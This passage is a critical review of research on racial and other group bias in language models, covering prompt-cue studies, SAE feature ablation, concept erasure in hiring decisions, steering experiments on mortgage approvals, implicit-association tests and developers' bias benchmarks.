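Police records are biased because officers record more drug offences and trespassing where they patrol more. Nguyen and Lin therefore compared homicides, which are nearly always discovered, with offences that depend on patrols. The two rates correlate at 0.89 in Chicago (a variance inflation factor of 4.8) but only 0.18 in Los Angeles (a factor of 1.03), so their effects are easier to separate in Los Angeles. There, all seven models gave lower ratings where there were more homicides, and none gave lower ratings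 for more patrol-dependent offences once homicides were held constant. However, the Los Angeles police data omit drug offences, so this comparison covers a narrow set of crimes.

In one of two further experiments on GPT-4o-mini, Nguyen and Lin paired neighbourhood names with the wrong city, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles" (Englewood is in Chicago). The ratings hardly changed (a correlation of 0.89 with the originals) and still followed crime in the name's real city. Nguyen and Lin conclude that the rating depends on the name and not the place. But the model may have recognised Englewood, ignored the wrong city and drawn on what it had learned about the real place.

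The other experiment added each neighbourhood's true crime ranking within its city to the prompt. If a model used the name only to estimate crime, the name should then have had no effect. In Chicago, the link between the name's effect and the Black share weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the link with the Hispanic share did not weaken (−0.59 before, −0.68 after), which is harder to explain by crime than any of the regression results.

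In models that were better at placing Los Angeles neighbourhoods in the right part of the city, the effect of a neighbourhood's name was more strongly linked to its Hispanic share. This pattern comes from only seven models, but it makes sense, since a model can't apply a neighbourhood's reputation if it doesn't recognise the name.

### What prompt experiments can show about internal representations

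Swapping cues shows that a change in the text changes the answer, and it works on closed models such as GPT-5.2, whose activations outsiders can't read. It says much less about why the answer changes. Suppose that every cue for a Black user activates the same internal representation, only to different degrees. The shift for one request would then be roughly:

shift = strength of the cue × effect of race on this request + effect of everything else in the cue

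A name might have a strength of 0.1 and a label a strength of 1. If the memory note or the chat history has a large effect of its own, that effect dominates, and the shifts for two cues correlate weakly even though both activate the same representation. Tonneau and colleagues' correlation of 0.66 across cue types is therefore compatible with either one shared representation of race or several separate ones.

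Their data would allow a better test. For each request, subtracting the White shift from the Black shift under the same cue cancels the no-cue answer and most of the memory note's effect. If names and labels act through the same representation, these differences should be large for the same requests under both cues. The reversals between cues are evidence against the simplest version of a shared representation, in which every Black cue pushes the answer the same way. But the reversals may come from the dialect and chat-history cues, whose Black and White versions also differ in wording or topic.

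Finding no effect is just as ambiguous. Coordinates barely changed the outputs of six models, but Nguyen and Lin cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark that found latitude and longitude encoded inside language models, so the models may have the information without using it. Likewise, OLMo never called an AAE user Black when asked, but it may still have inferred race internally. Probing for race and then erasing it, a test the dialect studies also lack, would show whether such an inference contributes to the 8 percent salary gap.

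## Removing a stereotype while keeping recognition of the group

Editing a model's internal state can also test whether a stereotype is separate from the model's knowledge of the group. If it is, deleting the stereotype should leave the knowledge intact. The edited model would still recognise Guadalupe Hernández as a name common among Latinos, and would still infer that a patient who once needed a Spanish interpreter may need one again, but it would stop adjusting her pain relief based on the stereotype. If the stereotype and the knowledge rely on the same components, deleting one should damage the other.

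To find out whether an edit removes a stereotype while keeping recognition of the group, researchers have to measure both after the same edit, which few do. Hu and colleagues, for example, reported how flipping neurons changed a model's predictions for patients it had misclassified, but did not report the effect on patients it had classified correctly.

### Names and jobs in Gemma

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, measured both group recognition and stereotyping in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight words and told it to write a label after each word. Some lists contained names, drawn from a set of 400 that covered four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders equally. Labelling the names tests recognition, because each name is common in one group. Other lists contained jobs from a set of 41, such as carpenter and engineer. Labelling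 a job with a race or a gender tests stereotyping, because a job doesn't determine the race or gender of the person who does it. In a third task, Gemma labelled each job with the education it requires, where some answers are more accurate than others.

The score for jobs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers are from a reference:

divergence = sum over labels of P × log₂(P / R)

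P is the share of Gemma's answers that used a label, and R is the reference share. For race and gender, R is the same for every label. For education, it comes from US labour statistics. Each job appeared eight times. If Gemma labelled it "male" every time, the divergence would be 1, and if it split the answers four and four, it would be 0. With four races the maximum is 2. (The study doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its normalised scores fit base 2.)

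Shan and Mueller chose features from ready-made SAEs by attribution and by correlation. Attribution estimates how much the probability of Gemma's answer would fall if a feature were set to zero. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activation tracks a label, whether or not the feature affects the answer. The researchers ablated the top 100 features per layer from each method at the word to be labelled. They also tried ablating only the features on both lists, and only the attribution features that were not on the correlation list.

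For gender, the best edit ablated attribution features found on the name task. It lowered average divergence for jobs from 0.686 to 0.644, or 6.1 percent, and raised accuracy on names from 87.3 to 88.0 percent. The drop in divergence is very small, and three changed answers out of about 328 would account for nearly all of it. Nearly all the jobs kept the same divergence, and Shan and Mueller list drops of 0.59 for cook and 0.54 each for CEO and supervisor. If one answer in eight changes, a job's divergence falls from 1 to 0.46, a drop of 0.54, and one answer in seven gives a drop of 0.59. The three listed drops add up to 1.67, and the average drop of 0.042 over 41 jobs comes to a total of 1.72.

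The effects for race were much larger. The table shows the results of ablating features found on the race version of the name task.

| Features ablated | Names given the right race | Divergence for jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Attribution, minus those also on the correlation list | 93.1% | 0.615 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |

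Ablating the attribution features cut the divergence by 34.2 percent and accuracy by 2.1 percent. Ablating the features on both lists left accuracy unchanged but raised the divergence by 96 percent, to close to its maximum of 2, so Gemma assigned almost every job a single race. The effect of the attribution edit also varied by job. Divergence fell by 1.27 for engineer and 1.45 for sheriff but rose by 0.36 for janitor and 0.26 for carpenter.

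Divergence could drop while accuracy stays steady even if Gemma uses the same features for stereotypes and for recognizing groups. Attribution picks features that support whichever label Gemma chose, so ablating them makes Gemma less sure of that label. Its answer changes sooner for a job than for a name like "Lakshmanan", because the job is weaker evidence of a group. Gemma can therefore lose some confidence and still label the name correctly. Comparing the jobs with names that Gemma only just labelled correctly would test this explanation.

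The results for education were the reverse. Ablating attribution features raised the divergence by 75.5 percent because Gemma's answers shifted to "Bachelor", which went from 75 to 100 percent of answers for teachers. Ablating correlation features lowered the divergence by 30.7 percent, but it also cut the share of "Doctoral" answers for lawyers from 100 to 43 percent, even though American lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate. Ablating the same features lowered gender bias by 4 percent and raised race bias by 3 percent. An edit aimed at one stereotype can therefore worsen another, a risk that *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also describes.

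### Features for dates, code and technical language

Few of the influential features were related to groups. The five that Shan and Mueller describe respond to numbers and periods of time, dates, scientific terms and programming syntax. They conclude that Gemma has learned to associate formal, technical language with some groups, and uses that language as a sign of competence when it assigns jobs.

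This experiment can't support that conclusion, because every prompt is the same bare list, so none is more formal than another. The prompts do impose a strict layout, with a dash between word and label and one pair per line. Features for code and structured text would help a model follow that layout regardless of its racial associations. The quality of the output fits this explanation. The researchers used perplexity to detect untidy formatting. Ablating attribution features raised the perplexity of Gemma's answers by 30 percent on average, but the most successful race edit raised it by only 3.4 percent.

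For race, recognition could be separated from stereotype in only one of the two formats. When Gemma had to write the label before the word ("Asian - Ming"), every ablation of race features reduced accuracy on names and increased racial bias.

A test on ordinary sentences went better. Winogender asks which person a pronoun refers to, and 240 of its 720 examples use a pronoun that goes against the usual gender of the occupation. Ablating attribution features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent. But ablating any of the other three sets of features raised it to between 78.3 and 78.9 percent, even though two of those sets have no features in common. Something that all the edits share, such as passing activations through an SAE, might explain most of the gain. Shan and Mueller don't report a run that ablates randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain comes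 from these shared effects.

Their two descriptions of the findings on race are hard to reconcile. They call stereotyping and recognition "mechanistically independent" in the summary, but call race bias "deeply entangled" with recognition in the discussion. They use "independent" for the best edit they found and "entangled" for the way many of the others failed. The results support a narrower claim, that for one model and one prompt format, removing certain features makes job labels a third less skewed by race and barely affects the labelling of names.

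### Layers where a stereotype is readable and layers where it matters

A researcher who wants to remove a stereotype also has to decide which layers to edit. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers where a probe detects a stereotype best with the layers that most affect the model's answer. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. It covers stereotypes about age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not race, so the results apply to ethnicity only by analogy.

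In one of the questions, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab on a phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. Asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama answered correctly in English, Spanish and Turkish but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

The researchers added either the correct or the stereotyped answer to each such passage and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two versions apart. The probes worked best in the middle of the network, at layer 15 of 32 in Llama (macro-F1 of 0.845) and layers 21 to 23 in the other two models (about 0.9). Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. But the stereotyped answer always contradicts the passage, so the probe could be detecting a wrong answer and not a stereotype. Adding passages in which the stereotyped answer is correct would distinguish these two possibilities.

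To estimate influence, they ran each model on a pair of related inputs, such as a question with and without the sentence that settles it, and calculated for every layer:

influence ≈ (rate at which the answer changes with the layer's state) × (difference between the two states)

Influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. The probe peaked earlier, by 53 percent of the network's depth in Llama, 48 percent in Gemma and 36 percent in Qwen.

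Part of this gap follows from the method. The model computes its answer from the residual stream after the final layer, so any information that matters has to be there by then. The estimate also assumes that the answer changes linearly, which is more accurate close to the output. Influence also began well before its peak. In Llama, it became detectable at layer 11, before the probe peaked at layer 15. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who edits only the layer where a probe works best, but it doesn't show that the stereotype has no effect until the last layers.

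Tumurchuluun and colleagues then ablated SAE features one at a time and measured how bias changed on a separate collection of stereotypes, in three of the four languages. They had picked features that responded differently to the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and the alternative ("grandson"). Of the 139 features with descriptions in one set, 123 matched the category they were chosen for. This is not surprising, because the two answers name different people, so a feature for older men would be selected even if it encoded no belief about phones.

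Ablating features had mixed effects on bias. With one set of SAEs for Llama, bias fell for 62.5 percent of the combinations of feature and stereotype type, but the average change was only −0.055. For disability, ablation increased bias by an average of 0.280 in Llama and reduced it by an average of 0.090 in Gemma.

The choice of SAE mattered as much as the choice of model. A second set of SAEs for the same Llama model gave an average change of almost exactly zero. In that set, about 10,800 of 32,768 features are active at once, compared with 50 in the first, so ablating one feature removes very little. A researcher who used only the second set might conclude that Llama's stereotypes can't be edited.

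To see whether an edit works the same way everywhere, they calculated for each feature:

specificity = standard deviation of its effects / average size of its effects

If ablating a feature changes bias by −0.10 in English, −0.12 in Spanish and −0.08 in Dutch, the score is about 0.16. If the changes are −0.20, +0.10 and −0.05, it is about 1.05. The researchers counted an effect as the same across languages if its score was below 0.5. Between 6 and 18 percent of features met this threshold, depending on the set of SAEs. No feature met it when they made the same comparison across social categories.

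The second finding comes partly from the choice of features. A feature that separates "grandfather" from "grandson" is unlikely to affect sentences about disability. Still, the results give no support for removing stereotypes with one general edit, and an edit tested only in English may not work in Dutch.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) make the strongest case that sensitive information can be removed cleanly, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They edited whole directions instead of individual features, building on earlier work on concept erasure. The best-known erasure method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute such as gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the attribute. A later method, LEACE, prevents linear prediction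 by making the average state identical for every group. Karvonen and Marks note that both methods were better suited to older models that condense a text into one vector than to models that generate text token by token.

In one study, researchers asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using real résumés that differed only in name and pronouns. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With a short, simple prompt, the four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. Adding details about a company, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, raised the gap to as much as 11 points in Mistral Small. In every model, the gap favoured Black candidates over White ones, and women over men.

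To remove the bias, they first took the average activations on prompts about Black people and on prompts about White people from an unrelated set of synthetic decisions. The difference between the averages, after scaling each component by how much it normally varies, gives a direction u of length 1. A reading is the dot product of a state with u. The edit is:

midpoint = (average reading for one group + average reading for the other) / 2

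new state = old state − (reading − midpoint) × u

Suppose the average readings are 4 for White names and −2 for Black names, so the midpoint is 1. The edit changes the reading to 1 for both a résumé from Todd Baker that started at 5 and one from Tamika Williams that started at −3, and leaves the parts of the activations at right angles to u unchanged. Setting the readings to zero, as in the two-dimensional example, would also make them equal, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit at every layer and every token, for race and gender together, so that later layers couldn't easily restore what the edit had removed from earlier ones.

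Afterwards the gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The table shows the side effects, with acceptance rates for the detailed prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Candidates accepted, before → after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 points |
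| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 points |

Gemma-2 comes closest to a clean removal, because the gap nearly disappeared while the model accepted about as many candidates as before and lost little general knowledge. The result for Gemma-3 12B is much less clean, because its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain so large a rise. Even if the model's race gap had been 11 points, as large as Mistral's, closing it by accepting more White candidates would add only 5.5 points to the average. Closing the gender gap, which was generally smaller, would add less than another 5.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient towards candidates it already favoured.

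### From names to colleges

They also tested the edit on an indirect cue that had not been used to build it. They removed the names from the résumés and added a line to each listing membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in most cases.

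This is close to the experiment that the studies of dialect and neighbourhoods lacked. The effect of the college shrank when the researchers removed a direction for race learned from other cues, which is evidence that the effect depended on that direction. The simplest explanation is that the models inferred race from the college and used it in the decision. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region, but a direction for race learned from unrelated prompts is unlikely to represent either.

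The study doesn't check whether editing every layer, in any direction, makes a model less sensitive to small differences between résumés. Removing arbitrary directions would test this. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did something similar by steering with differences between names from the same race, which changed far fewer decisions than steering with differences between races. The college test is also narrow, because a résumé can suggest ethnicity through hobbies, volunteering and languages. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used these cues to test whether models can recover a candidate's background from anonymised résumés. The study also doesn't include Latino or Asian candidates. The edit would move their readings to the midpoint between Black and White too, with unknown effects.

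An earlier study, Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), found that such edits transfer less well. It tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applicants. The researchers looked for a part of the model's internal state that, when swapped between two applicants, gave the same decision as swapping their names. In Gemma, the part that worked best covered 500 of the state's 2,048 dimensions, and averaging it across applicants cut bias by 37 to 57 percent.

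The edit Nguyen and Tan found on university admissions also worked on hiring, but it could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. If names and labels acted through exactly the same representation, an edit that neutralised one should also neutralise the other. The contrast with Karvonen and Marks may come from model size or from the methods. Nguyen and Tan trained 500 dimensions to reproduce decisions on one prompt format, which leaves a lot of room to fit details of that format. Karvonen and Marks took one direction per trait from simple averages and applied the edit everywhere.

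### Information that a linear edit leaves behind

Most of these edits assume that group information lies along straight directions. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested how well this assumption holds when reading that information from a model. They trained two classifiers on the last hidden states of models from eleven families to recognise which groups a text mentions or targets, or whether its author writes in AAE. One classifier was linear, and the other had an extra hidden layer that let it learn curved boundaries. The eight datasets included biographies, stereotyped sentences, tweets and hate speech.

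The linear classifier did slightly better overall, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's d of 0.079). The more complex one did clearly better on tweets in African American English and on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments. Its advantage on Jigsaw carried over to other datasets, so it had probably learned something about the groups themselves and not just Jigsaw's labels. It also did better with Llama-3.2-1B, though not consistently with other Llama models. Scores depended far more on the dataset than on the classifier. The linear classifier's average score, where 1 is perfect, was almost exactly 1 for gender in biographies but at most 0.31 for the groups targeted in one hate-speech collection.

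Schröder and colleagues recommend starting with linear classifiers, which is reasonable for finding group information, but a linear edit may not remove all of it. Suppose the internal state has two numbers, and texts about one group lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while texts about another lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the average state (0, 0), so LEACE would have nothing to remove, and no straight line separates them. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every text about the first group and −1 for every text about the second. The neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen multiply two readings of the state, so a model could compute that product. Training a non-linear classifier on the states after the edit would show whether group information remains in practice.

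### What a successful removal proves

The three main editing studies measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers edited | Test of bias | Test of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and Mueller | 100 features per layer, at one word | Labels for jobs | Labels for names |
| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | One feature at a time | Stereotyped statements in three languages | None |
| Karvonen and Marks | One direction each for race and gender, at every layer and token | Interview decisions | None |

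Karvonen and Marks reduced bias the most and the most consistently, but they give little evidence on whether the model still recognises the group. Their edit gives every candidate the same value along the race direction, so it probably makes the model worse at recognising a candidate's race. They say they aimed to stop race from influencing decisions, not to remove everything the model associates with it. For hiring that may be enough, since a developer can switch the edit off when a user asks where a surname comes from. Their result shows that the model can judge résumés without one signal of race, but not that a stereotype can be removed while knowledge of the group stays.

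An edit that reduces bias can still miss a direct link between a cue and a trait. If a model associates Boyle Heights with interpreters without first inferring that a resident is Latino, removing the direction for "Latino" would leave that link in place. The same edit also may not reduce both biased descriptions of a group and biased decisions about its members, though *Fairness Pruning* (2026) notes that both are mixed in the same weights. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), however, making three open models forget stereotyped concepts improved the fairness of their later socioeconomic decisions.

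A model can also still recognize a group after an edit removes a stereotype, even if recognition and the stereotype share components. For example, the model may have several ways to tell that "Lakshmanan" is an Indian name but only one way to link engineers with Asians. Deleting a component that both use would then damage the link but leave recognition intact. An edit that fails to remove a stereotype is also hard to interpret, because backup components can preserve the stereotype.

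Neuropsychologists face this problem with brain injuries and look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs speech but not reading and another does the reverse. Shan and Mueller's results show a similar pattern for race, though they don't present them that way. Ablating attribution features from the name task made the job labels 34 percent less skewed and barely affected names. Ablating correlation features from the job task cut accuracy on names from 94.9 to 81.1 percent and made the job labels 11 percent more skewed. Both results can't be explained by the model having a backup way to recognize names, or by names being stronger evidence of race, so this is the best sign that recognition and stereotyping rely on partly different components. But divergence, the measure of skew, records only how lopsided the answers for a job are, not which race the model chose. A job that Gemma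 always labelled "Asian" before the edit and always labelled "White" after it would score 2 both times.

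## What outputs on sensitive inputs reveal about the model

Karvonen and Marks began with a gap in interview rates and edited the models until it closed. A bank that tests a model before using it may find no gap. Equal answers could mean that the model ignores race, or that it registers race but this test doesn't bring out an effect.

### Equal approvals for 1,500 pairs of applicants

In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England asked Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The draft does not represent the Bank's views. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price). They differed only in the name, drawn from 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. The researchers blocked every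 token except A (approve) and B (deny).

Gemma approved 27.27 percent of applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, and it approved just the White applicant in 12 of them and just the Black applicant in 10. With so few differences, the overall gap on applications like these is, by a rough calculation, at most about three quarters of a percentage point. Gemma's confidence, measured as its score for A minus its score for B, didn't differ by race either.

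The researchers then compared the residual stream at the last token, where the model produces its decision. At each layer they averaged over all pairs:

difference = average of (state with the Black name − state with the White name)

The length of this vector rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the rise as the model amplifying a signal about race, and the fall as a last safeguard that suppresses that signal before the model answers.

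The raw length of the difference can mislead, because every layer adds to the stream and the whole vector usually gets longer too. The difference was about 1 percent of the size of the state at layer 24, where it began to grow, and still about 1 percent at layer 46, where it peaked, so it grew roughly as fast as the rest of the stream. The fall at the end may also be an effect of rescaling. Gemma rescales the stream just before it scores the vocabulary, and if the last measurement comes after that step, every difference shrinks with it. The names do leave a trace at the point of decision, but it's less clear that the model strengthens the trace and then suppresses it.

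### Steering at forty times the normal difference

To test whether the trace could affect decisions, they steered Gemma with this difference at strengths up to 40. They used 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 White and 31 Black applicants. Pushing the approved White applicants towards the Black average at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same push in early or late layers did little. When they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse every approval.

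At strength 40, a vector that is normally 1 percent of the state becomes about 40 percent of it. Suppose Gemma approves an applicant with a confidence of 3, and a Black name lowers that confidence by 0.08. Gemma would still approve the applicant, but steering at strength 40 would lower the confidence by 3.2 and reverse the decision. Steering can therefore reverse nearly all decisions even when the original effect is too small to change almost any real one. A large push may also have effects that a small one doesn't have at all, because a transformer's response isn't linear. The experiment shows that the middle layers can turn this direction into a denial, but not that they do so when the model reads an ordinary application.

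The result for layer 46 has a similar problem. That layer's difference is much longer than layer 24's, so a strength of 10 means a bigger push. The result therefore doesn't show that the later layer carries a clearer signal about race.

A test closer to normal use would remove the difference between the names instead of multiplying it. A researcher could move both names to the midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did, and see whether Gemma's confidence changes. No change would suggest that the model wasn't using the information. To show that the model suppresses it, a researcher would need to find the component responsible, ablate it and see a gap in approvals appear. Tripathy and Buckmann describe the equal approvals as suppression, but their experiments don't show whether the model suppresses the information or just doesn't use it.

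### Placebo names and a reversal in Qwen

As a placebo test, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer decisions. This is evidence against the idea that any change of name would have the same effect. But if the pairs were random, averaging alone would produce much of this result. Individual White names may differ a great deal, but those differences cancel out over hundreds of random pairs, while consistent differences between the Black and White lists don't. Race may not be the only consistent difference, since the Black names might also be rarer in text or split into more tokens. A stricter placebo would compare common White names with rare ones, or scale the same-group differences up to the length of the racial one before steering with them.

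The effect also depended on which way applicants were steered. Steering approved Black applicants towards the White average reversed few decisions, and steering denied applicants of either group had little effect. The two researchers infer that the hidden information works asymmetrically. If the direction simply lowered confidence one way and raised it the other, steering denied Black applicants towards the White average should have produced more approvals. But the denied applications could simply have been harder to reverse. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of all applications, and many of those had very low credit scores and were probably far from the approval threshold. Comparing approvals and denials of equal confidence would test this.

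Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups equally and showed a growing internal difference. But steering worked best on applicants with Black names, the opposite of Gemma, and in later layers. If steering brought out a stereotype about Black borrowers that both models had learned from similar text, I would expect it to push decisions the same way in both. The reversal suggests that the link between this direction and approval is partly an accident of each model's training. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent. In the layers where it had any effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half.

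They also searched for the signal with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma, ranking about 16,000 features per layer by how much their activation differed between Black and White applicants. None of the top features was recognisably connected to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may be too small to have a feature for it. Ahsan and Wallace did find a feature for Black patients in an older Gemma, but they searched long hospital notes, which contain many more cues than a single name. The draft also reports that changing the instructions or lightly retraining the model can make a racial gap in approvals appear.

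### Fair on direct questions, biased on word lists

A model can also pass one test of its outputs and fail another. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first ran GPT-4 on standard benchmarks. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. In 98 percent of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information.

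They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. In one run GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words, including "marvelous" and "joyful", and "black" after all eight negative ones. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using the same −1 to 1 score as the German dialect study. Nineteen of the stereotypes showed up in the average scores, and the two exceptions involved names of Asian and Hispanic origin.

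The same test finds bias in medical contexts. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 across several models and clinical topics, and 0.61 for race.

Bai and colleagues also had models write short profiles of two job candidates, one Black and one White, and then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. In a follow-up on GPT-4 alone, each extra point on the word-association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs were part of the text it was continuing, and some of the link could come from the model staying consistent with them.

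When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, GPT-4 was less biased but still not neutral. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for dialect in two tweets rated side by side. The mortgage applications also came one at a time, so their equal approvals may be partly due to a format that makes bias hard to see. To test this, researchers could give Gemma both applications in a pair and only one loan to award.

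### When "black" could be a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model responds differently to direct questions and word lists because it often doesn't treat "black" as a race.

Researchers compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Both versions share the same pre-training, so alignment is the main difference. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched direct and indirect forms. In the direct form, for example, they asked the model how far it agreed that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". In the indirect form, they listed the two objects and told the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other.

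The table shows how often the answers linked black with the negative word. An unbiased model would score close to 0 on the direct prompts, because it would reject the statement, and 50 percent on the indirect ones, because it has to choose.

| Prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
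| Indirect, with a note that these are colours | not given | 93.6% |
| Indirect, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | not given | 38.5% |

Alignment nearly removed the bias on direct prompts but increased it on indirect ones. When given names, the bias reversed, and the aligned model linked Black names with the negative word less than half the time. Telling the model the words were colours made almost no difference, which suggests it was already reading them as colours.

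To check this inside the model, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its activations for "black" and "white" from the indirect prompts and copied them into a question asking whether a masked word refers to race or colour. Then they calculated:

race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

In the aligned model, the score was 0.188 for "black" and "white", 0.189 when the prompt called them colours, and −0.345 for names. In the base model, all three scores were slightly below zero. The researchers hypothesise that recognising race triggers safeguards learned during alignment, and that reading "black" as a colour does not trigger them.

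They tested this by strengthening the model's representation of race. When they replaced its activations for the two words with those from the text "Race: black and white", the biased share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The new activations came from ordinary text at their normal strength, so the result is better evidence about normal use than pushing activations by 40 times the usual difference. Replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning the early layers on 431 examples that treat the two words as races had a larger effect, cutting the share to 42.3 percent, but the examples also discuss racial disparities, so the model may have learned to talk about bias as well as to recognise race.

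The argument has two weak points. The internal analysis and the edits mostly used the 8B model, which was biased on 61.1 percent of direct prompts even after alignment, so it lacked the pattern the study set out to explain, near-fair direct answers alongside biased indirect ones. It is also debatable whether linking the colour black with the word "tragic" is a racial stereotype, since English has many such uses, like black moods and black days, that need not refer to people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a defensible standard for harm to readers, but a poor measure of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

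### Clear names, ambiguous words and the form of the question

Ambiguity explains part of the contrast with the mortgage study. Names like DeShawn almost certainly refer to a person, and in both studies the aligned models kept some internal trace of race for names and didn't disfavour Black names in their answers. But the form of the question also differs between the studies.

| Study | Cue | Task | Result |
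|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Names | One application at a time | Equal approvals |
| Sun and colleagues | Names | Pair two names with two words | Slightly favours Black names |
| Sun and colleagues | "black", "white" | Pair two words with two words | Strong bias against "black" |
| Bai and colleagues | Black and White job candidates | Pair two people with two jobs | Bias against the Black candidate |

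Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt in the last row is plainly about two people, and a comparison between them still brought out a bias. No study in the table used an ambiguous word in a one-at-a-time decision, so the effects of the cue and the format can't be fully separated.

Reasoning before answering also lowers measured bias in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran Bai's word test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 to 0.49) and Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times) barely changed. OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that comparison is between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. An auditor who tested Claude without reasoning would report about three times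 as much bias as one who tested it with reasoning.

Reasoning hardly changed the results for skin-tone words such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because these words have common meanings unrelated to people, which fits the idea that a model needs to recognise a group before its safeguards apply. The largest drop with reasoning came in the test that pairs race with guilt. In Sun's experiment, by contrast, inserting activations about race reduced the link with guilt from 100 to 82.5 percent, a smaller reduction than for the other two links. The models and methods differ, so these results don't refute each other, but no single account of recognition and suppression yet covers both.

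### The bias tests that developers report

Developers also publish results on BBQ, the test on which GPT-4 did so well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), the document released with the model, lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that the model generally matches or outperforms its predecessor in areas that include bias, such as in acknowledging opposing views in political discussions. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as Anthropic's lens for training and evaluating Claude for bias.

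OpenAI has a comparable automated test for political bias. According to an internal OpenAI document reported on by Fox News, the test found less bias in GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (2026) highlights cyber capabilities, harmful requests and protections for users under 18.

BBQ and the even-handedness test grade what a model writes, and none of Anthropic's three headings refers to the model's internal states. Anthropic may still have studied bias in those states elsewhere in the cards or in unpublished research. GPT-4 answered 98 percent of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly but paired every negative word on a list with "black", so a good BBQ score is weak evidence of how a model will do on indirect tasks. Political even-handedness is a separate question, since a model can present both sides of a tax debate fairly and still give a user worse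 medical advice because of her name.

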